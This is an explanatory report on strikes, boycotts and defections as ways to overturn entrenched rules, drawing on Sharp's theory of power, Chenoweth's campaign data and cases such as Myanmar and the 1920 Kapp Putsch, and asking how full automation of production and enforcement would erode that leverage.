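# Strikes and mass noncooperation against entrenched rules once labor is automated

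## What does it mean to overturn a rule by refusing to cooperate?

In mass noncooperation, large numbers of people fight a political conflict by withholding something their opponent relies on, such as their work, purchases, taxes or obedience. Strikes and boycotts are its familiar forms. Movements have used it to raise wages, push laws through reluctant legislatures and bring down governments in countries as different as Serbia and the Philippines.

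Noncooperation works, when it does, because people in power need other people, an idea that the American political scientist Gene Sharp developed into a theory of power. The extent of that need depends partly on technology. A ruler whose machines could grow the food, run the power stations and police the streets would have much less to fear from a strike. The hardest rules to overturn would be those that nobody can lawfully change without the consent of the people who benefit from them.

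### How a rule gets out of reach

A majority vote is formally enough to repeal most laws. An entrenched rule is one that ordinary procedure cannot change, or that can change only with the consent of a particular person or body, called the veto holder.

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) distinguishes formal entrenchment, such as requiring a very large majority to repeal a rule, from functional entrenchment, which leaves the rule legally open to repeal but changes who has the power to repeal it. No legal barrier protects Social Security, the US pension programme, but it created a large group of people who defend it. In Wisconsin in 2011, a Republican legislature sharply cut the bargaining rights of public-sector unions, which tend to support Democrats, and exempted the unions that had endorsed the governor. Unions also organize strikes, so a law that weakens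 them helps protect every other rule that a strike might have threatened.

Entrenchment isn't inherently sinister, since constitutions also use it to protect civil rights. A crowd that wants to remove a veto may also want to remove somebody's rights, and the mechanics are the same whether the rule protects a veto or a right.

The political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a "veto player" (also called a "veto holder") as an individual or collective actor who must agree before the status quo can change. In his later book, *Veto Players* (2002), he reasons that each veto player will accept only the outcomes that he prefers to the present rule. If A₁ is the set of outcomes that the first player would accept, A₂ the set that the second would accept, and so on, then the only possible changes are those in the overlap, A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ, which Tsebelis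 calls the winset of the status quo.

Suppose one of these players prefers the present rule to every alternative. His set is empty, so the overlap is empty too, whatever the other players want and however many voters support them.

In a footnote, Tsebelis sets aside cases in which a player receives a specific benefit for accepting an outcome he would otherwise reject. Noncooperation also gives a veto holder a reason to accept such an outcome, but it does so by penalizing him for as long as he refuses.

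Myanmar in March 2020 is a clear real example of an entrenched rule. The military had drafted the 2008 constitution while it ruled the country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Burma’s Military Blocks Constitutional Amendments* (2020), the commander-in-chief could appoint officers to 110 of the 440 seats in the lower house and 56 of the 224 in the upper, or 166 of 664 in total. An amendment needed the votes of more than 75% of all members, which means at least 499. Elected politicians could fill only the other 498 seats, so an amendment would have failed by one vote even if all of them had supported it.

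Reformers still tried to lower the threshold to 70%, but the proposal failed in 2015 (Reuters, *Myanmar military retains veto after constitution change vote fails*, 2015). Aung San Suu Kyi's governing party later proposed 114 amendments. In March 2020, the one that would have ended the officers' blocking power failed with 64% of the vote, and a plan to shrink their share of seats over ten years failed with 62%. Human Rights Watch (2020) called the arrangement "a calculated Catch-22", which is fair because the officers could use their veto to block its abolition.

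### What people can withhold

Civil resistance is the broadest term for what people do when lawful procedure fails them. It means organized, unarmed struggle by civilians through protest, noncooperation and disruption. It takes place outside official channels such as elections and lawsuits, though movements often use those too. Merriman and Barrach-Yousefi (2021), in *Glossary of Civil Resistance*, divide its methods into acts of omission, in which people refuse to do what others expect or the law requires, and acts of commission, in which they do something unexpected or forbidden, such as occupying a building.

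Noncooperation is an act of omission, such as refusing to work, rather than an act of commission, such as blockading a road. The distinction matters a great deal once labor is automated, because a refusal to work hurts an opponent only if he wanted those people to do the work, while a blockade hurts anyone who needs the road, even if he doesn't need the people blocking it.

A boycott is a refusal to start or continue dealing with someone, meant to influence their behaviour. Most boycotts are refusals to buy, but people also boycott elections, schools and courts. A boycott can put pressure on its target indirectly. In one case that Merriman and Barrach-Yousefi quote, activists in Port Elizabeth, South Africa, declared a boycott of white-owned businesses in 1985 to demand that troops withdraw and the government release political prisoners. Shops lost about a third of their trade, and the white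 owners then began pressing officials to give way.

A strike is a stoppage or deliberate slowing of work, and a general strike is a work stoppage across many industries at once, often with a political demand. Brecher (2025), in *Social Strikes in American History*, a survey by a historian of the labour movement, notes that "general strike" now often covers student walkouts and popular uprisings of all kinds. In 2012, for example, the Occupy movement called a "general strike" for May Day. Thousands of people protested in dozens of American cities, but few if any walked out of their jobs. Some critics complain that this loose usage hides the power workers have to halt production. Brecher keeps the wide meaning, but this report uses the narrow one because automation threatens that power.

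In an earlier essay for Waging Nonviolence, a publication about protest movements, Brecher also separates a protest that lasts a day or two from an open-ended struggle for power. A one-day stoppage mostly shows how many people are angry and how well they can organize, while an open-ended one is meant to make the opponent's position unbearable. Unions in many countries hold political strikes fairly routinely. In March 2025 alone, there were general strikes in Belgium, Argentina, Serbia and South Korea. American unions rarely hold them, in part because US law restricts unions from striking over issues outside their own workplace.

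All these methods draw on leverage, the loss that one side can impose on the other by ceasing to cooperate. Larger groups often have more leverage, but not always. A few hundred air traffic controllers may have more leverage over a government than a million pensioners. Even a very large crowd has almost no leverage of this kind if the opponent can do without its work, money and obedience.

### Concessions, rules and rulers

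People often mean different things when they say strikes "work." A movement may want a concession, a change to a rule, or the removal of a ruler, and success at one does not imply success at the others.

Brecher's example of a concession is from the US government shutdown that began in December 2018, when President Trump refused to sign any budget without money for a border wall. Airport security officers and air traffic controllers began calling in sick, and Sara Nelson, the head of a flight attendants' union, called for a general strike. After 35 days, with flight delays spreading, Trump agreed to fund the government for three weeks. Brecher credits the threat of a general strike, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the absences, which were already disrupting airports. The gain was temporary and changed no rules, and Trump soon declared a state of emergency to build his wall.

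In 1969, West Virginia coal miners went on strike, against the wishes of their own union's president, to make the state compensate victims of black lung, a disease that miners get from coal dust. Within five days 42,000 of the state's 44,000 miners had stopped work, and they stayed out for 23 days, until the legislature passed a compensation law. This is a strong case, but a limited one, because the legislature already had the power to pass the law and lacked only the will. If the law had needed the mine owners' consent, frightening the legislators would not have been enough.

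Removing a ruler may leave the rules untouched. If a veto belongs to an institution, it remains when the person exercising it leaves. Mass protest drove out the governor of Puerto Rico in 2019, and someone else took over the office. Merriman and Barrach-Yousefi count the Egyptian movement of 2011 as a success because it achieved its stated goal of ending Hosni Mubarak's presidency, but add that it could not create a lasting democracy afterwards.

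Merriman and Barrach-Yousefi list four "mechanisms of change" by which pressure could move a veto holder, three of them named by the activist George Lakey and one added by Sharp. In conversion, the opponent changes his mind. In accommodation, he doesn't change his mind but decides that giving way would hurt him less than carrying on. In nonviolent coercion, noncooperation has deprived him of control over the situation, so he has to accept the demands. In disintegration, the opponent's organization falls apart and nobody is left to concede anything.

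Conversion does not require leverage, so in principle it can work however much labor is automated. But it is unlikely to work on someone who profits from the rule and has heard the arguments many times. The other mechanisms all depend on the opponent needing people for something.

### The people who produce and the people who enforce

A ruler needs his subjects to produce and to enforce. Producers grow, build, transport, repair and calculate, and the ruler lives off part of what they make. Enforcers include soldiers, police and prison guards, as well as the clerks and judges whose paperwork is needed to carry out an order. A strike is a refusal by producers to work. When enforcers refuse to carry out orders, or change sides, it is usually called defection.

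Enforcers are usually far fewer than producers, and their refusal can count for more. In Myanmar, the army's power rested on more than its formal veto. In February 2021, less than a year after the failed amendments, it overthrew the elected government. It could do this because soldiers obeyed, not because it held a quarter of the seats. The protests that followed grew into a civil war. Reuters reports in *Myanmar's Min Aung Hlaing criticises ASEAN, sets out government agenda* (2026) that the war has killed some 100,000 people. The junta's leader now holds the presidency after a widely criticised election. In this case, public anger and disruption on a huge scale did not dislodge a veto holder that kept enough armed men on its side.

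The two dependencies also reinforce each other. Soldiers need food, fuel and pay, which come from production, and a ruler needs soldiers to force strikers back to work. Who can still refuse therefore depends on which work machines take over. If machines run the factories but people still guard them, the guards can refuse. Farmers can still refuse if only the policing is automated, but they face a police force that will never sympathize with them.

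Full automation means that machines can do all the work that production and enforcement need. People might still keep their jobs for years after that point, out of habit or because the law protects them, but a strike would do little damage if machines could take their places at once. Partial automation means that machines do some of the work and people are still needed for the rest.

No country has fully automated its labor, and every strike so far has taken place in an economy that needed people. But partial automation covers a wide range, and workers' leverage need not shrink in proportion to the number of jobs. If a few technicians keep an otherwise automatic power grid running, they may have a great deal of leverage.

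### A country with a council

An invented country produces 1,000 units of output a year, where a unit is a fixed bundle of everything people make there. Its charter requires a council's consent for any change, including changes to the council's own powers. The council benefits from the current charter and refuses every amendment proposed through the lawful procedure. In Tsebelis's terms, the winset is empty, so voting will not change the charter.

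Before automation, people do the work behind all 1,000 units, and the police, soldiers and officials who carry out the council's decisions are people as well. Suppose the population calls a general strike and demands a new charter. The present charter is worth R to the council, and the council expects to lose L by holding out. It has no reason to consent until L exceeds R. If it then consents, even grudgingly, that is accommodation. But citizens could also draw up a new charter themselves, and if the police declined to break up their assembly, the council's refusal would no longer have any effect.

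The population has something to bargain with here, but even so, it is uncertain whether either thing would happen. The strikers have to eat, some will go back to work, and the council may guess correctly that it can outlast them.

After full automation, the charter, the council and the council's answer are the same. The country still produces 1,000 units a year, but machines now produce all of them, guard the council's building and carry out its orders. The population calls the same general strike, everybody joins, and output stays at 1,000. The strike adds nothing to L, and there is no officer who might refuse to clear the square.

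For the country before automation, the question is how often, and under what conditions, people can raise L above R or persuade the enforcers to stand aside. For the country after automation, the question is whether anything the population could still refuse to do would matter to the council. If nothing would, the remaining question is what people could have secured earlier, while their refusal still mattered.

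## Why should withdrawing cooperation weaken a ruler?

The argument that rulers depend on their subjects' cooperation is much older than the modern strike. Étienne de La Boétie probably wrote *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* in 1548, when he was a French student of about eighteen. He wondered why a million people would put up with one cruel man who has only two eyes and two hands. He concluded that the tyrant borrows the eyes that spy on his subjects and the arms that beat them from the subjects themselves, so nobody has to attack him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," he wrote (in Harry Kurz's 1942 translation), and compared the tyrant to a colossus that falls once its pedestal is removed.

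Withdrawing cooperation from a tyrant is hard. La Boétie attributed this partly to habit, since people born into servitude take it for the natural state of things. But he thought the real secret of domination was a chain of interests. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder, he wrote, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand under those, until millions have some stake in the arrangement. He thought this chain protected a tyrant far better than guards do, and claimed that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards.

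La Boétie wrote as though wanting freedom were enough to win it, which is hard to reconcile with the chain of service he described. People near the top of the chain lose money if they stop serving, and a peasant at the bottom gains nothing by being the only one who stops. His account leaves open how a million people would come to want freedom on the same day.

### Six sources of power

Four centuries later, Gene Sharp built a theory on the same idea. He set it out at length in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) and more briefly in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990). He rejected what he called the monolithic view, in which power is durable and belongs to whoever reaches the top of a society. He argued that rulers have no power of their own and draw it from six sources, each of which other people can restrict.

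| Source | What it consists of | How people can restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The belief that the ruler has a right to command | They reject that right, or give their loyalty to a rival government |
| Human resources | The number of people who obey, cooperate or give special help | They refuse in numbers too large to police |
| Skills and knowledge | What those people know how to do | Administrators and technicians quit, or do the job badly on purpose |
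| Intangible factors | Habits of obedience, a shared faith or a sense of mission | Widespread defiance breaks the habit |
| Material resources | Property, money, raw materials, transport and communications | They stop producing, delivering or paying |
| Sanctions | The punishments a ruler can use | Police and soldiers refuse orders, conscripts stay away, arms workers strike |

Sharp's central claim is that all six sources of power depend on obedience. This is easy to accept for the first four. It is a little harder to accept for material resources, because a ruler can own a coal mine outright. But even then, the mine yields nothing unless somebody works it.

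Sharp argued that even a ruler's sanctions depend on his subjects' cooperation, for two reasons. First, somebody has to carry out the arrests, so a ruler can punish some of his subjects only while others obey him. Second, sanctions "must also operate through the volition, or will, of the subject", as Atack (2016) quotes him in *Transformative Nonviolence, Power and Social Change*. Jailing a miner, for example, does not get coal dug. Sharp (2013) adds in *How Nonviolent Struggle Works* that states usually imprison or execute people to punish disobedience, which does not achieve the purpose of the original order.

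The second reason holds only when the ruler wants the person to do something. A ruler who wants coal needs a miner who is willing to dig, but he can clear a square without the protesters' cooperation by having them carried off or shot.

Sharp also asked why people obey. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (Martin, 1989) lists his seven answers: habit, fear of punishment, moral obligation, self-interest, psychological identification with the ruler, indifference, and a lack of confidence in their ability to do anything else. Even if an organizer helps people overcome their fear, they may still obey for other reasons, such as keeping their pensions.

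Sharp's answer to the problem La Boétie left open was organization. A ruler can deal with isolated subjects one by one, however many there are. They become dangerous to him when they belong to bodies that can act without his permission, such as unions, churches, towns and political parties. Sharp called these bodies "loci of power" and expected a society that had lost them to be nearly helpless.

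Sharp argued that noncooperation weakens a ruler more when more people disobey, more institutions join them, and the ruler depends more on those people and institutions. A campaign can recruit more participants, but it may have little control over how much the ruler needs them. Sharp recognized that some rulers depend less on the people they govern, such as foreign occupiers, who draw most of their administrators and soldiers from elsewhere. Still, he maintained that all rulers need some cooperation from the people they govern, which critics dispute for rulers who live on oil money or foreign support.

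### Pillars of support

A source of power such as authority is too abstract to picket, so an organizer planning a campaign needs to know which people supply the ruler's power and where to find them. Robert Helvey, a career US Army infantry officer who met Sharp at Harvard in the late 1980s, worked on this problem with Sharp's help. In *On Strategic Nonviolent Conflict*, Helvey (2004) calls the organizations through which the six sources reach a ruler "pillars of support". They include the police, the army, the civil service, the media, business, workers and religious bodies.

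The planner has to work out which pillars the regime depends on most, why the people inside them obey, and what might change their minds. The answers differ between pillars. Police officers usually live among the people they police, so they have neighbours and relatives who can contradict the government's account of the protesters. Helvey repeats a story Sharp collected in Norway about local police who were ordered to arrest a man during the German occupation, and who asked his family to tell him the day, hour and minute they would come for him.

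Soldiers are harder to reach because many armies have their own housing, shops and schools. Helvey advises movements to start appealing to them long before a crisis, and to convince them that their families will be safe and their careers will continue under a new government. When protesters seized the Serbian parliament in October 2000, the army did not intervene. Helvey thinks this was partly because the movement was clearly winning and members of the military wanted a place in whatever came next.

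He expects civil servants to wait too. Their livelihoods depend on obedience, so few will openly oppose a government until its other pillars have visibly weakened. If everyone is waiting for someone else to move, a regime can look solid for years and then collapse within days, or it can continue to look solid because nobody moves.

Helvey tells movements not to treat everyone in a pillar of support as an enemy. This is partly decency, but it also follows from the theory, since a policeman who expects prison after a revolution has a strong reason to prevent one.

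### Which routes to success need dependence?

Conversion is the only one of the four mechanisms of change that needs no leverage, but Sharp thought it happened only occasionally. Good examples are hard to find. Helvey's is Burma's military regime, which restricted the teaching of English after 1962 and relented more than two decades later. By his own account, though, foreign investors were avoiding a workforce that couldn't speak the language of international business, and foreign institutions had stopped accepting Burmese medical graduates. The generals seem to have relented because they saw that the policy was hurting them.

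That looks more like accommodation, which Sharp considered the most common mechanism. It requires the ruler to want something that resistance puts at risk, but that doesn't have to be the resisters' labor. Helvey mentions that the governments of Burma and China often released a few prisoners when important Western visitors came, presumably because they cared about foreign opinion. So a ruler who no longer depended on the resisters economically could still accommodate them.

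Rulers tend to make concessions on things they can do without. In 1988, Lithuania's Communist authorities tried to calm a growing democracy movement by recognizing the Lithuanian language and letting people raise the national flag over a historic site. A ruler would lose much more by giving up a veto that keeps him in power.

Nonviolent coercion works only if the ruler depends on other people, and Sharp describes three ways it can happen. Defiance may spread too widely for the available forces to repress, the economy or administration may stop, or soldiers, police and officials may refuse to act. A stoppage works only against a ruler who needs people to produce, while the other two rely on his need for people to enforce his orders. Disintegration is the same process carried further, so it requires the greatest dependence.

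Movements also try to convert soldiers and officials, which is different from converting the ruler, though the two are easy to confuse. A soldier who comes to believe in the cause may refuse to fire. The ruler's own views haven't changed, and the soldier's change of heart matters to him only because he needed the soldier.

### Why repression can backfire

Rulers often respond to mass refusal with violence. Sharp thought that violence against people who do not fight back can weaken the side that uses it. He called this "political jiu-jitsu", after the martial art in which a fighter turns an opponent's force against him.

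Noncooperation can weaken a ruler through its effects on several groups. People who had stayed at home may join the resistance. Foreign governments may impose economic or political penalties. The ruler's own officials and troops may begin to doubt what they are doing, work less diligently, and in some cases mutiny. Sharp insisted on nonviolent discipline for this reason. If protesters shoot at soldiers, the soldiers fear for their own lives, and the government's claim to be restoring order sounds more plausible.

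According to Sharp, a ruler's violence can backfire. For that to happen, news of the violence has to get out, people have to care about it, and those people must be able to withdraw something the ruler needs, because outrage alone does him little harm. These conditions are demanding, and governments can work against them. Helvey notes that in Burma in 1988 and China in 1989, the authorities sent in army units from outside the area because they considered them more reliable than local forces.

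### Berlin, March 1920

These refusals took place within a few days during the Kapp Putsch, a failed coup in Germany. The Treaty of Versailles had limited the size of the German army, and the government had begun to dissolve the Freikorps, armed bands of former servicemen. One Freikorps unit, the Ehrhardt Brigade, refused to disband. On the orders of General Walther von Lüttwitz, it marched on Berlin to install Wolfgang Kapp, the director of a group of agricultural banks, as chancellor.

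The generals were the first to refuse, and they refused the elected government. During the night of 12 March, the defence minister, Gustav Noske, asked them to stop the brigade by force. All but one advised against it, saying that the German army does not shoot at the German army. The ministers decided to flee. In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, Brecht (1966), then an official in the Chancellery, recalls being handed a call for a general strike by the government's departing press chief, who had written the names of the Social Democratic ministers on it by hand. Brecht passed it to the newspapers.

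Early on Saturday, 13 March, Brecht collected the Chancellery's metal stamps, without which Kapp's decrees would look unofficial, and put them in his overcoat. A man then came in with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked Brecht whether he would work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht replied that he knew only Chancellor Bauer and walked out with the stamps.

The union leader Carl Legien also called for a general strike that day. The appeal went out at 11 a.m. and the strike had started by midday, according to the historian Chris Harman, quoted in Spartacus Educational's *The Kapp Putsch*. On Sunday, two rival socialist parties united behind the strike, the artist Käthe Kollwitz wrote in her diary, extracts of which appear in *Käthe Kollwitz on the Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch*. Monday, 15 March, was the first full working day of the strike. Traffic stopped, and Berlin's electricity, gas and water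 failed, according to GHDI, an online archive of German historical documents. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, also refused to pay the putschists.

By Wednesday, 17 March, Kollwitz found the city completely cut off, although an emergency technical service had restored electric light in the western districts. Even in 1920, a strike in the power stations was weaker if someone else could run them. Kapp and Lüttwitz gave up that day. Their troops were showered with insults as they left Berlin on Thursday, and some opened fire, killing about a dozen people, according to GHDI's *The Kapp-Lüttwitz Putsch in Berlin*.

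Historians and participants have divided the credit between the workers and the officials. Sharp quotes the historian Erich Eyck, who credited both the general strike and the higher civil servants' refusal to collaborate. Brecht, who had some reason to favor officials because he was one, gave equal weight to the workers, the loyalty of most senior officials and the shallowness of the venture.

The officials' refusal and the strike happened in the same few days, so it is hard to say what either would have achieved alone. The unions kept the strike going until 22 March to press their own demands on the restored government, and in some industrial areas strikes continued until troops suppressed them. These strikers lost against a government that had a working administration and soldiers who would act against them. This suggests that the officials' refusal mattered more, since it denied Kapp the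 money and administration he would have needed to break the strike or wait it out. The strike probably left him no time to replace the officials. This evidence is weak, though, because the later conflicts had different aims, and in the Ruhr they included fighting between Communists and the army.

Sharp and Jenkins argue more generally in *The Anti-Coup* that holding government buildings is different from controlling a state, and that noncooperation can prevent those who hold the buildings from gaining control. This is right, but the Kapp case is a favourable one. Kapp had been in office for only a few hours when he asked people to obey him, and Brecht could refuse by pointing to the constitution and a lawful chancellor. Brecht observed that officials had no such easy answer twelve years later, when the constitutional president appointed the new chancellors. People who want to overturn an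 entrenched rule usually face that harder situation. In Myanmar, the constitution gave the officers their veto, so an official who cared only about legality would have sided with them.

### Is it really consent?

Sharp often described cooperation as consent, but Brian Martin, a sympathetic critic, thought this described much of the power in modern societies poorly. The division between rulers and subjects fits a dictatorship reasonably well but fits capitalism badly, because there may be no ruler to disobey. Martin points out that factory workers could in principle leave and start producing somewhere else, but if the new site belonged to someone else, the police would evict them, and the old firm would hire replacements. Their employer isn't free either, since he may go bankrupt if he gives up the profits that his competitors are making.

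Bureaucracy raises a different difficulty because almost everyone in it both takes and gives orders. Patriarchy, the system through which men dominate women, rests on upbringing, expectations, the division of labor and violence, and women can't end it by declining to take part. In *Power in Nonviolence Theory* (2010), an entry in The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace, Martin adds that talk of consent can seem to blame women for their own oppression.

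He also has doubts about Sharp's loci of power. Many trade unions, though they look like ideal bases for resistance, have come to terms with employers and suppress strikes they did not call. West Virginia miners faced this problem in 1969, when they had to defy their own union's president.

Martin defends Sharp mainly on practical grounds. Activists can act on a simple theory, and good activists already understand the local power structure. Grand theories of capitalism tend to leave people without any specific action to take. This is a fair reason to teach Sharp's theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is true.

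Atack offers a better reply, drawing on the Marxist writer John Holloway. Holloway starts from the structure of capitalism instead of individual choice, and still concludes that rulers depend on the people they rule, because capital depends on the labor that creates it. A worker who would go hungry without his wages has hardly consented to anything, but the factory still stops if he and his colleagues stay home. Sharp's argument rests on the claim that rulers depend on cooperation, which can be true whatever makes people cooperate.

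Martin's criticism explains why withdrawal is difficult and why it may change less than people hope. The Iranian revolution of 1978–79 succeeded largely through mass nonviolent action, but the new system soon became repressive. One reason Martin gives is that the Shah's bureaucracy and armed forces were still there for the next rulers to use.

He also noticed that Sharp had no analysis of technology. A community that can feed and shelter itself is better able to refuse cooperation than one that relies on distant suppliers, so what "withdrawing support" involves in practice depends on the technology people rely on.

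### The people in the machinery

In 1984, Koen Koch objected that modern states have accumulated so many sources of power that losing popular support would barely affect them. Martin replied that Koch was counting only people outside the state. Police and soldiers can also withdraw their cooperation, and Martin's encyclopedia entry adds the people who feed, clothe and arm them, so the state always needs someone else's help, however concentrated its power is.

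Sharp's early essay *The Technique of Nonviolent Action*, republished by the Satyagraha Foundation, contrasts war, which tries to destroy an enemy's equipment, transport and factories, with nonviolent action, which denies him human assistance. Resisters can leave every tank and factory intact, because a ruler cannot use them without crews and workers.

Full automation would give a ruler tanks that need no crew and factories that need no workers. Machines would then supply the labor, skills, material goods and punishments. They could not make people believe in his right to command, and his authority might collapse completely. But in Sharp's theory, lost authority weakens a ruler because people stop doing what he needs them to do. The theory assumes that every source of power depends on people who can refuse, which would no longer be true for this ruler.

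## How often has mass noncooperation worked?

Sharp and Helvey argued mostly from historical cases, which can support almost any view of noncooperation. For example, it worked in Germany in 1920 but failed in Burma in 1988. To find out how often it works, researchers have to count the failures as well as the successes.

Erica Chenoweth, now a political scientist at Harvard, began counting the successes and failures of civil resistance because they doubted the theory behind it. Chenoweth was finishing a doctorate on terrorism in 2006 when they attended a workshop on the subject, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). The readings drew on successes in Serbia, the Philippines and Poland, but Chenoweth kept thinking of failures such as Hungary in 1956 and Tiananmen Square in 1989. Maria Stephan, a political scientist also at the workshop, challenged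 Chenoweth to design a study to settle the question. The two built the Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO) dataset, which researchers have argued about ever since.

### Counting campaigns

Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. To count as a campaign, a movement had to pursue a political goal through a sustained run of visible actions. It could last days or years, but it needed recognizable leadership, which ruled out riots and spontaneous outbursts. Almost all the campaigns aimed to replace a regime, expel a foreign occupier or secede, which researchers call "maximalist" aims.

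Stephan and Chenoweth started their list of nonviolent campaigns from the literature on nonviolent conflict, checked it against encyclopedias and case studies, and asked experts what they had missed or misclassified. They took the violent campaigns mainly from databases of civil wars. They counted a campaign as nonviolent if it was entirely or mainly nonviolent, and as violent if its members committed a significant amount of violence. Many movements use both kinds of methods, as the African National Congress in South Africa did over its history.

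A campaign counted as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. A campaign that won significant concessions short of its goal, such as limited autonomy, counted as a "limited success". All others counted as failures, including campaigns still going in 2006 that had won nothing significant.

By these definitions, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

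To test whether this gap arose because nonviolent campaigns face gentler governments, Stephan and Chenoweth looked separately at campaigns that governments had met with violence. They used a statistical model to allow for other differences, such as how democratic the country was and whether foreign states helped either side. The nonviolent campaigns still had more than six times the odds of success of the violent ones. Odds are different from success rates. For example, raising a campaign's chance of success from 20% to 60% multiplies its odds by six. In the same model, defections by security forces more than quadrupled the odds of success, while international sanctions made no measurable difference.

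Their main explanation was that nonviolent campaigns drew more participants. In the data, nonviolent campaigns were on average about four times as large as violent ones, and 20 of the 25 largest campaigns were nonviolent. Older people, for example, can join a boycott more easily than a guerrilla unit. In their later book of the same title, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) argue that large numbers help a campaign survive repression, change tactics, disrupt daily life and win over some of the regime's supporters.

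This result fits Sharp's theory but doesn't test it very closely. The nonviolent category covers marches as well as strikes, so 53% is the success rate of movements that mostly avoided violence, not of strikes or noncooperation in general. Successful campaigns usually combined protest with noncooperation, and a count of whole campaigns can't show how much each contributed.

### The 3.5% rule

In 1995, the political scientist Mark Lichbach proposed that 5% of a population could topple a government, and that no movement could hope to grow beyond that because most people would rather let others take the risks. In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth reported that nearly every campaign in the NAVCO data with active participation from at least 3.5% of the population had succeeded. All the campaigns that reached that size were nonviolent.

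Activists adopted 3.5% of the population as a target, especially in the United States after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025. In the United States, that is almost 12 million people. Chenoweth's team estimates that between 2 million and 4.8 million people joined the "No Kings" demonstrations against Trump on 14 June 2025, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. The demonstrations were among the largest in the country's history, but they drew less than half the target number.

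The rule describes the campaigns that happened to grow that large. It doesn't show that a campaign stuck at 3% would win if it found the extra people. A campaign may also grow because it is succeeding. Ordinary citizens, like Helvey's civil servants, may wait for a regime to weaken before they turn against it. If they do, a campaign that is already winning will grow just before the end, which raises its peak size.

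Some campaigns have won with far fewer people. According to Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth's more recent work with Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking suggests that even a very small movement can set off a cascade of defections if it focuses on the regime supporters most likely to waver.

Other campaigns, in Brunei and Bahrain, passed 3.5% and still lost. Both countries were small monarchies with powerful protectors. Brunei had Britain, and Bahrain had Saudi Arabia, which sent troops. Poland is a less clear-cut case. The trade union movement Solidarity had 10 million members within months of the 1980 Gdańsk shipyard strike, far more than 3.5% of the population, but the Communists stayed in power until 1989. Union membership isn't the same as turning out at a peak event, but the Polish case suggests that a government can survive a very large movement for years.

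Chenoweth now calls the 3.5% participation threshold a rule of thumb. In a 2020 paper that the Harvard Kennedy School quotes, they wrote that momentum, organization, strategic leadership and staying power are probably as important as the number of participants, and often have to be in place before a movement can reach 3.5%.

The rule also doesn't account for leverage, since a student counts as much as a power-station engineer. If 3.5% of a population stayed at home for a day, it would barely affect most economies unless those people held unusually important jobs. Chenoweth argues that a crowd of that size can still frighten a government because a much larger share of the population probably sympathizes with it. The ruler can get an idea from the crowd of how many workers, officials and soldiers might stop cooperating next, which is a threat only if he needs them.

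### Success has become rarer

*Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) introduced NAVCO 2.1, a later version of the data that follows 389 campaigns year by year from 1945 to 2013, including the Arab uprisings. The paper found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had fallen since 2001. These campaigns still involved many more people than violent ones and had far fewer deaths per head, but incidental violence by dissidents had become more common.

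*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) used a larger set of 628 campaigns from 1900 to 2019, 325 of them overwhelmingly nonviolent. This time a campaign counted as a success only if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. The success rates below exclude limited successes.

| Campaigns | Nonviolent | Violent |
|---|---|---|
| The original 323, 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% |
| The 565 that had begun and ended, 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% |
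| Since 2010 | under 34% | 8% |

The 120-year average doesn't show most of the change over time. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40% from the 1960s until about 2010, peaking at 65% in the 1990s. After that, it fell to about half its peak. The success rate of violent campaigns fell by an even larger proportion, so nonviolent campaigns went from succeeding about twice as often as violent ones to about four times as often.

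At least 96 new nonviolent campaigns began between 2010 and 2019, up from 60 in the decade before, which had been the record.

The recent success rate looks worse compared with the 1990s than with the end of the Second World War, when it was only 21%, according to Holmberg (2023) in *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts*. The 1990s, just after Soviet power collapsed in Eastern Europe, may have had an unusually high rate.

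These are still the newest clearly defined figures. In 2025, Harvard Magazine repeated the figure of under 34%. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists a version of NAVCO that runs to 2021 but has no release date yet. The published rates therefore leave out the uprising in Myanmar after the 2021 coup and everything since.

Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, says on its website that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. This is much bleaker than Chenoweth's 34% success rate, so the two figures must cover different campaigns or define success differently. The lab may be leaving out independence movements, or counting a movement as successful only if democracy followed. The 34% figure is safer to use because Chenoweth specifies what counts as a campaign and as a success.

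### Why has it become harder?

One possibility is that governments have learned to counter mass uprisings. Autocrats used to be taken by surprise, but now they have decades of examples to study. They infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, which frightens off supporters and makes a crackdown easier to justify. They also watch activists online and spread propaganda through the same networks.

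In 2020, Chenoweth accepted that governments may have become better at anticipating and suppressing nonviolent resistance, but was more doubtful of another explanation, that movements now face more entrenched regimes. Regimes tend to look immovable until they fall, and then observers decide they were weak all along. Omar al-Bashir, for example, seemed secure in Sudan before an uprising ended his rule in 2019. Calling a regime entrenched only because it has not yet fallen doesn't explain why it survived.

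Chenoweth also had doubts about another explanation, that the United States had stopped pressing its allies to respect human rights. The sociologist Daniel Ritter had argued that autocrats who relied on democratic patrons could not risk being seen shooting protesters. Egypt's army, for example, depended on foreign aid and was very aware of Western scrutiny in 2011. But the United States had also helped install dictators in Iran, Chile and elsewhere. Chenoweth thought the behaviour of foreign governments had usually mattered less than mass participation and defections.

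Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved about 2% of the population in the 1980s and 2.7% in the 1990s, but only 1.3% since 2010. The share of movements with a violent fringe was between 30% and 35% from the 1970s until 2010, then rose to more than half.

By 2025, Chenoweth was putting more emphasis on governments' actions. Harvard Magazine reports that Chenoweth considered the decline in defections, especially by security forces, even more significant than changes in protest tactics. Governments had purged officers whose loyalty they doubted, trained the rest to resist protesters' appeals, and sometimes brought in forces from abroad.

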